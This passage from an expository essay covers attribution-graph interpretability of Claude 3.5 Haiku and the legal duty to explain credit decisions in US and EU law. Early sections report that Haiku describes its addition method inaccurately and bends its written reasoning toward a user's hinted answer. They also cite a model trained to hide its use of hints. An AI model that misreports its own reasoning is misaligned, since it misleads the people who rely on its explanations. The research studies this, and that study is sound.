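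The researchers then reversed the features for the last digit of 36 in the original model. The last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9 and an unchanged tens digit. When they suppressed the last digit of 59 instead, the same logic predicted 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. The graph was therefore more useful for predicting which part of the answer would change than what it would change to.

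When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same set of features as before. They think Haiku's description differs from its computation because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training data, which people wrote about their own methods.

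Haiku got every two-digit sum in the test right, just as the explanation "it carried the 1" would predict, so comparing answers could not have exposed the mismatch. The graph is better evidence for the paths it contains than against a carrying step, because the error nodes hide some of the calculation. But the interventions do show that Haiku's account leaves out paths that affected the answer.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that such gaps are common. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude can describe only a small set of its internal representations, and that a much larger amount of automatic processing underlies them.

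Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case in which Haiku's written reasoning followed a hint. Haiku had to calculate a cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph showed that Haiku worked backwards from 4 to get a "cosine" of 0.8. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar later applied ready-made transcoders to a small model that they had trained to use hints without mentioning them.

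### How much of the calculation a graph captures

The addition case is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues measured the method more systematically, mostly on an 18-layer research model:

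| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the substitute alone, without error nodes, picks the same next token as the 18-layer model | 50% |
| Error in reproducing the MLP layers' outputs | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching it off, over 20 prompts | 0.72 |
| Similarity between predicted and actual changes one layer after an intervention (1 means the same direction) | about 0.8 |

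The first figure comes from prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident, so it excludes the easiest cases. The last figure gets much worse in later layers because the errors compound.

The intervention results also need careful reading. If a graph has feature A exciting B, and B exciting C, then suppressing A in the original model lowers B almost automatically. This is because the researchers hold attention constant, so A's contribution to B is a fixed calculation. Only the effects on C and on the final word could show that the graph is wrong, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the model's output as the most important check. The tests are also coarse. The team usually changed whole groups of features at once, often pushed them to negative values, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

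The method fails completely on some prompts. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why Haiku refused. Freezing attention causes another kind of failure. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the original graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to it.

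*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. In the "Sally" example, the relevant parts of the model attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in those parts, Haiku produced common aunts' names instead. But the method replaces the transcoders with features that influence one another nonlinearly, and Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting connections may be highly specific to the prompt.

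A more basic worry is that the substitute may match the model's outputs by a different mechanism. Olah (2025) built a simple case in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. The training data repeated one list, which began 1, 1, 1 and continued with zeros. The substitute learned a special feature for that list, because the training penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. It produced the right output using a feature the original network doesn't have.

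Olah answers his own worry by arguing that the substitute has to match the original after every layer, which leaves it little room to diverge. Two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program. In the toy case, the memorised feature disappeared when the substitute was also required to respond to small changes as the original does.

Cross-layer transcoders can diverge from the model more than this suggests, because an early feature can write directly to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a small network that computes a logical formula in known steps. The transcoder could replace a chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts that gave the same results. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A substitute with separate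 features for each layer showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. They note that merging makes the graph easier to read but may hide steps the model takes.

All this makes a graph much better at revealing an influence than at ruling one out. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method finds no problem in a model, that is only modest evidence that the model is safe. Likewise, an applicant's age could have played a part in her refusal even if the graph showed no path between them.

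### Why one prompt is easier than every prompt

Ameisen and colleagues would prefer a wiring diagram that holds for all inputs, and they say their graphs fall short of that goal. The substitute model has weights that stay the same for every prompt, but two things make them hard to interpret.

The first is attention. One feature can influence another directly through the running total or through attention, and only the direct part has a constant weight. If the direct weight is 0.4, and attention adds 0.2 in one prompt and nothing in another, the connection is worth 0.6 in the first prompt and 0.4 in the second. Researchers can record where attention went for a single prompt, but a diagram for every prompt would have to include the rules that direct attention.

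The second is interference. Millions of features share the same running total, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, often by accident. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. Many of the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. A single-prompt graph avoids the problem because an inactive source contributes zero, however large its weight.

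One remedy is to give more weight to pairs of features that are often active together. This made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret, but it greatly changed their ranking. It can also miss inhibition, because if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, however important the connection is.

The other remedy is to study a narrow subject. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on two-digit sums, most of the connections made sense and formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. So, at least for arithmetic, an explanation can cover more than one prompt without covering all of them.

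It may be harder to find for other tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits, small parts of a model that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. Circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another, so a single circuit for the whole task can blend several mechanisms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of individual neurons were fairly specific to a task but much less consistent within it. Circuits made of larger components shared most of their parts even across unrelated tasks.

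### Labels that depend on other prompts

These graphs seem to show that someone can explain one output without understanding the whole model. A default graph for one acronym prompt had 55 nodes, and its readers did not need to know what the millions of other features do. Researchers intervene in the original model, on the same prompt. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", a result that does not depend on understanding anything else about Haiku.

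But "Texas" is a label, and the evidence for it comes from other texts that activate those features. The team also needed a second prompt, about Oakland, to find the "California" features. Without labels, they could report only that weakening one group of units and strengthening another changed the next word, which would hardly explain the answer.

A label describes what a feature does across many inputs, so it can be wrong even when every number in the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues made such mistakes with arithmetic, where labels are unusually easy to check. Judging by text examples alone, they mistook the feature for adding 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. They corrected this by plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve.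 A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore be a group of features that the researchers put together, and the features in it would differ between prompts.

The dependence on other inputs also makes labels testable. The "6 + 9" feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year, 1995. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, so predicting it means adding 36 to 59. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the label describes what the feature does outside plain sums.

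An attribution graph therefore depends on more than the one case it explains. It requires access to the whole model, both to train the substitute and to intervene, and accurate labels for the features in the graph. Those labels require some knowledge of how the model behaves across many inputs, but far less than an understanding of the whole model.

Acquiring this knowledge takes skilled labour. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, a trained reader usually understands the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations replicated and extended the method, and *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to image generators. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that handles both images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.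 *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping of features, though the grouping ignores where features are in the model and how they influence one another.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with correct labels, more than one explanation may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from algorithms and looked for matches inside a network, they found that several algorithms matched and that one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

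A single output can have more than one circuit when parts of the network are redundant. Suppose a network answers "yes" if either of two units is active, and both are active. Each unit is a sufficient circuit by itself, and the two circuits share no units. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the answer, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

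The same mechanism can also have more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. The unit computes "and" if "high" stands for true, but it computes "or" if "low" stands for true, because its output is low whenever either input is low.

The problem also occurs in larger networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can have several circuits that overlap little but are all faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same result. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences between these results don't change it.

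In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply, arguing that circuits can look different but compute the same thing. They studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" and has to produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but each mostly worked on the tokens used to extract the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with the same kind of tokens also gave different circuits, so much of the variety came from the extraction process.

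As a control, the team trained small models to use two different mechanisms, and their tests told the two apart. They also found that a common way of scoring circuits, which keeps every connection leaving a chosen component, can overstate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Their reply covers simple tasks in fairly small models, and they still advise against treating one discovered circuit as the only mechanism.

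Attribution graphs avoid some of this, because the substitute and the prompt fully determine the unpruned graph. But a different substitute would give a different graph, as the "Copenhagen" example showed, and pruning and grouping add further choices. The results of interventions don't depend on these choices in the same way. Haiku answered 98 after a particular change to its internals, whatever diagram led the researchers to try it. A claim about how Haiku adds is stronger, and more than one diagram might support it.

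Two circuits can each be enough to produce an answer, as an applicant's approval can have two minimal sufficient reasons. The two explanations conflict only if someone presents one circuit as the only way the model could have reached that answer.

Some decisions may be more likely than others to have several explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took small groups of neurons that seemed to explain a language model's answers and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. If lending models behave similarly, borderline cases will be the most likely to have several explanations, and applicants probably have the most reason to contest those cases.

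## Explanations given to people in credit, advertising and law

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Congress introduced the requirement in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses an application must send a notice stating the "principal reasons". The requirement also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit. According to Shanklin and colleagues, who use these notices as a case study, the requirement is meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct a mistake in their files.

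False reasons serve neither purpose. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The law therefore requires an account of the decision, but the only thing the lender must disclose about the system is which factors it scored.

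### From a score to a list of reasons

The interpretation gives two examples of how a lender can choose the reasons, but it doesn't require any particular method. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. It then names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

The reason a lender gives in a denial notice can depend on which applicants it uses for comparison. Suppose a lender approves anyone with 32 points, and an applicant has 14 points for credit history and 10 for debt. People who only just pass average 20 and 12, so she is short by 6 on credit history and 2 on debt. A very strong applicant might have 22 and 20, which would make her shortfalls 8 and 10. If the lender gave only her largest shortfall as the reason, it would cite credit history under the first comparison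 and debt under the second, and both comparisons are accurate.

A complex model may have no points to compare. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued a circular on this problem. *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that lenders had to give precise reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not choose from its sample checklist when the listed reasons did not accurately describe the real ones.

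The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to 12 May, and Shanklin and colleagues report the withdrawal of the 2023 one. A 2026 rule then removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. The rule kept the notices and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The regulator no longer explicitly warns lenders about inscrutable models, but the statute and the official interpretation still require lenders who use them to give accurate reasons.

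### A bank's proposal for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues, researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo, proposed for writing these notices. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure goes like this:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
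3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, and record how much each switch raises the predicted risk of default. Average over every order of switching.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The averages are Shapley values that start from one reference profile instead of the whole population, a method called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap. It measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default.

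The legal setting gives good reasons to prefer some references over others. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should involve the standard for approval. One of the regulator's two examples compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know how she differs from them, not from the bank's best customers. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should be an approved profile close to the decision boundary. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The law does not forbid that choice, since the regulator's other example compares the applicant with everyone who applied.

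The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of one's available credit) together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | B-Shap value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
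|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B-Shap divides the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Suppose the utilisation figure is a mistake and the applicant needs to lower her log-odds by 3.5 to get the loan. Correcting that figure alone would be enough, but the notice doesn't mention it, and correcting either factor it does mention would not be enough.

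Shanklin and colleagues also work out what the procedure implicitly tests. The implicit test replaces a random group of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, then records how far the log-odds fall and what share of the factors named in the notice were in the group. The procedure picks the notice for which these two numbers are most strongly correlated. With four factors, the random group is a single factor 4/11 of the time, a pair 3/11 and a group of three 4/11. Nearly two-thirds of the replacements therefore change several factors at once, although an applicant with one wrong entry needs to know about a single change.

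Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would not solve the problem. Suppose an applicant has both a short history and high utilisation, and a penalty of 4 applies if either is present. Improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives both factors zero and could omit the real reason for the refusal. B-Shap gives each factor 2.

The regulation does not specify how to divide a joint effect. B-Shap avoids counting the same effect twice, which is a reason to use it if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap between the applicant and the reference. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the law that requires this meaning, and the law's aim of helping people find errors can be a reason to reject it. A bank could compute every B-Shap value exactly and still be unable to justify the list of reasons it sends.

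### The European right to an explanation

European law requires more than a list. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

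A court in Vienna appointed an expert to decide what information the agency had to give her. According to the expert, this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency would also have had to give her other scores it had produced with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check that the information was accurate.

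On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let the person see which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement by itself. The company must explain the system even if it is complex.

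The court also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed, although "how far" seems to require more than one changed profile. The suggestion fits awkwardly with the rest of the ruling, because systems that apply quite different procedures can share all their counterfactuals, as the two programs for the lender's rule did. The court seems willing to accept a statement about results as an explanation of a procedure, at least when the procedure would be too complicated to follow.

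The ruling covers both the system and the decision, since it refers to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the recipient to check that the decision was really based on it, but the Court of Justice did not include such a test in its answer. With the formula and her own data, CK could have recalculated her score. A counterfactual would be easier for her to understand, but to check it she would need someone to run the agency's system again.

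Companies often answer requests like CK's by saying that the method is a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot make a general rule that trade secrets prevail, as Austria had tried to do. The authority or court will therefore sometimes see how the system works, but the ruling requires it to weigh the competing interests, not to test whether the explanation is true.

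### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that can apply even when a person took part in the decision. Under the current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

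So Article 86 also covers both the decision and the system, but it requires less explanation of the system than the Court of Justice did. A bank could presumably explain that the model produced a risk score and that a loan officer refused everyone above a certain score, without explaining how the model calculated the scores. The courts will have to decide whether "main elements" includes the reasons behind the score. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it probably adds little when the decision is fully automated.

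The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. A few days before that date, an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that dates the amendment does not address stay the same.

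The right in Article 86 may not help many people yet. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that its model does not have that status before December 2027. The amended transitional rules, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, are a larger obstacle. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to the companies that use it only once its design changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts a bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps its old model. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The GDPR right has no exemption for older systems.

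### When the lender and the applicant want different things

A company that is legally required to explain a decision produces the explanation itself, even though the explanation may help to overturn that decision. A bank that has refused a loan, for example, gains nothing by giving the applicant grounds to challenge the refusal. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this conflict of interest makes methods such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search unsuitable for meeting the law's aims. They accept that these methods help when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug a model or a company builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it.

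Their argument does not require the bank to lie or to build a deceptive model. It can choose the explanation method and its settings, the model, and often the reference data, and each choice gives it some control over the reasons. Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with standard datasets:

- On German Credit, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
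- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model of a typical borrower also worked for a second model that had made the same decision.
- On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- In an invented example with two population groups, comparing a person with her own group instead of with everybody moved almost all of the SHAP credit from one feature to another.

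A bank can defend any of these choices as reasonable, so an applicant or a judge has little basis for objecting to the one that suits the bank best. Bordt and colleagues add that people normally come to trust an expert's explanations by testing them over a long relationship. A refused applicant may deal with the bank only once, so the bank loses little if its explanation is poor.

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations do not help an examiner even when she has access to the model. To check that they have anything to do with the model, she has to be able to query it, and then she can test its decisions for discrimination directly and ignore the bank's explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg later proved that explanations are difficult to audit without such access, which strengthens the argument. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to leave companies this discretion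 should forbid black-box models for such decisions. They expected models that people can read to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict.

The argument about discretion is convincing, but Bordt and colleagues go further and say that a complicated model has no true reason for its decision. A hundred counterfactuals can all be true, and two models can have different correct explanations. Some statements are also false whatever method produced them, such as a notice that cites a factor the model never uses. Regulators can reduce the remaining discretion by fixing some of the choices. For example, they could require every lender to compare applicants with people who only just passed and to use the same method for everyone, though the lender would still choose the model.

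The claim that explanations become redundant holds for an examiner, but not for an applicant, who cannot query the model. Even an incomplete notice can help her. If it cites a delinquency and she has never missed a payment, she can dispute the entry, whether or not the lender had other reasons. Shanklin and colleagues find this error-correcting purpose in American law, and it requires only that the stated factor counted against her. Contesting a decision as discriminatory is much harder, because the lender can give her a true but minor reason and leave out the one that would support her case.

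CK's case supports both sides. The agency's information was poor, but it helped her, because a score showing very good credit could not explain a refusal for bad credit. The Austrian court treated the mismatch as a sign that the information was false, and the Court of Justice held that if there was such a difference, the agency had to explain it. But a more careful company would have sent her a score that matched the refusal. Also, an Austrian court had first found in 2019 that the agency owed her an explanation, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that decision.

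### Checking explanations in the field

The experiments of Bordt and colleagues show only what a company could do. It is hard to find out what companies actually do, because the true reasons for their decisions are usually secret. Advertising is a partial exception, since anyone can buy an advertisement and so know some of the reasons why people see it.

Researchers could test a platform's explanations of why users see an advertisement by placing their own advertisements, choosing the audience, and asking volunteers in that audience to pass on the explanations they receive. If the researchers had targeted people by age and city, they would know that an explanation mentioning only the city was incomplete, and that one saying the advertiser had also selected people by income was false.

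Even then, the researchers would know only the advertiser's part in the decision. If the platform's own software chooses which eligible users see each advertisement, an explanation could describe the targeting perfectly and still omit that choice.

Researchers who study loan refusals can only compare a notice with the applicant's file, the decision, and notices that other people received. This can reveal a wrong entry or a contradiction like the one in CK's case. If it reveals nothing, the stated reasons may be the real ones, or the lender may have chosen reasons that fit. Asking applicants whether they found the notice helpful would measure its plausibility, but someone has to run the lender's model to find out whether the notice is faithful.
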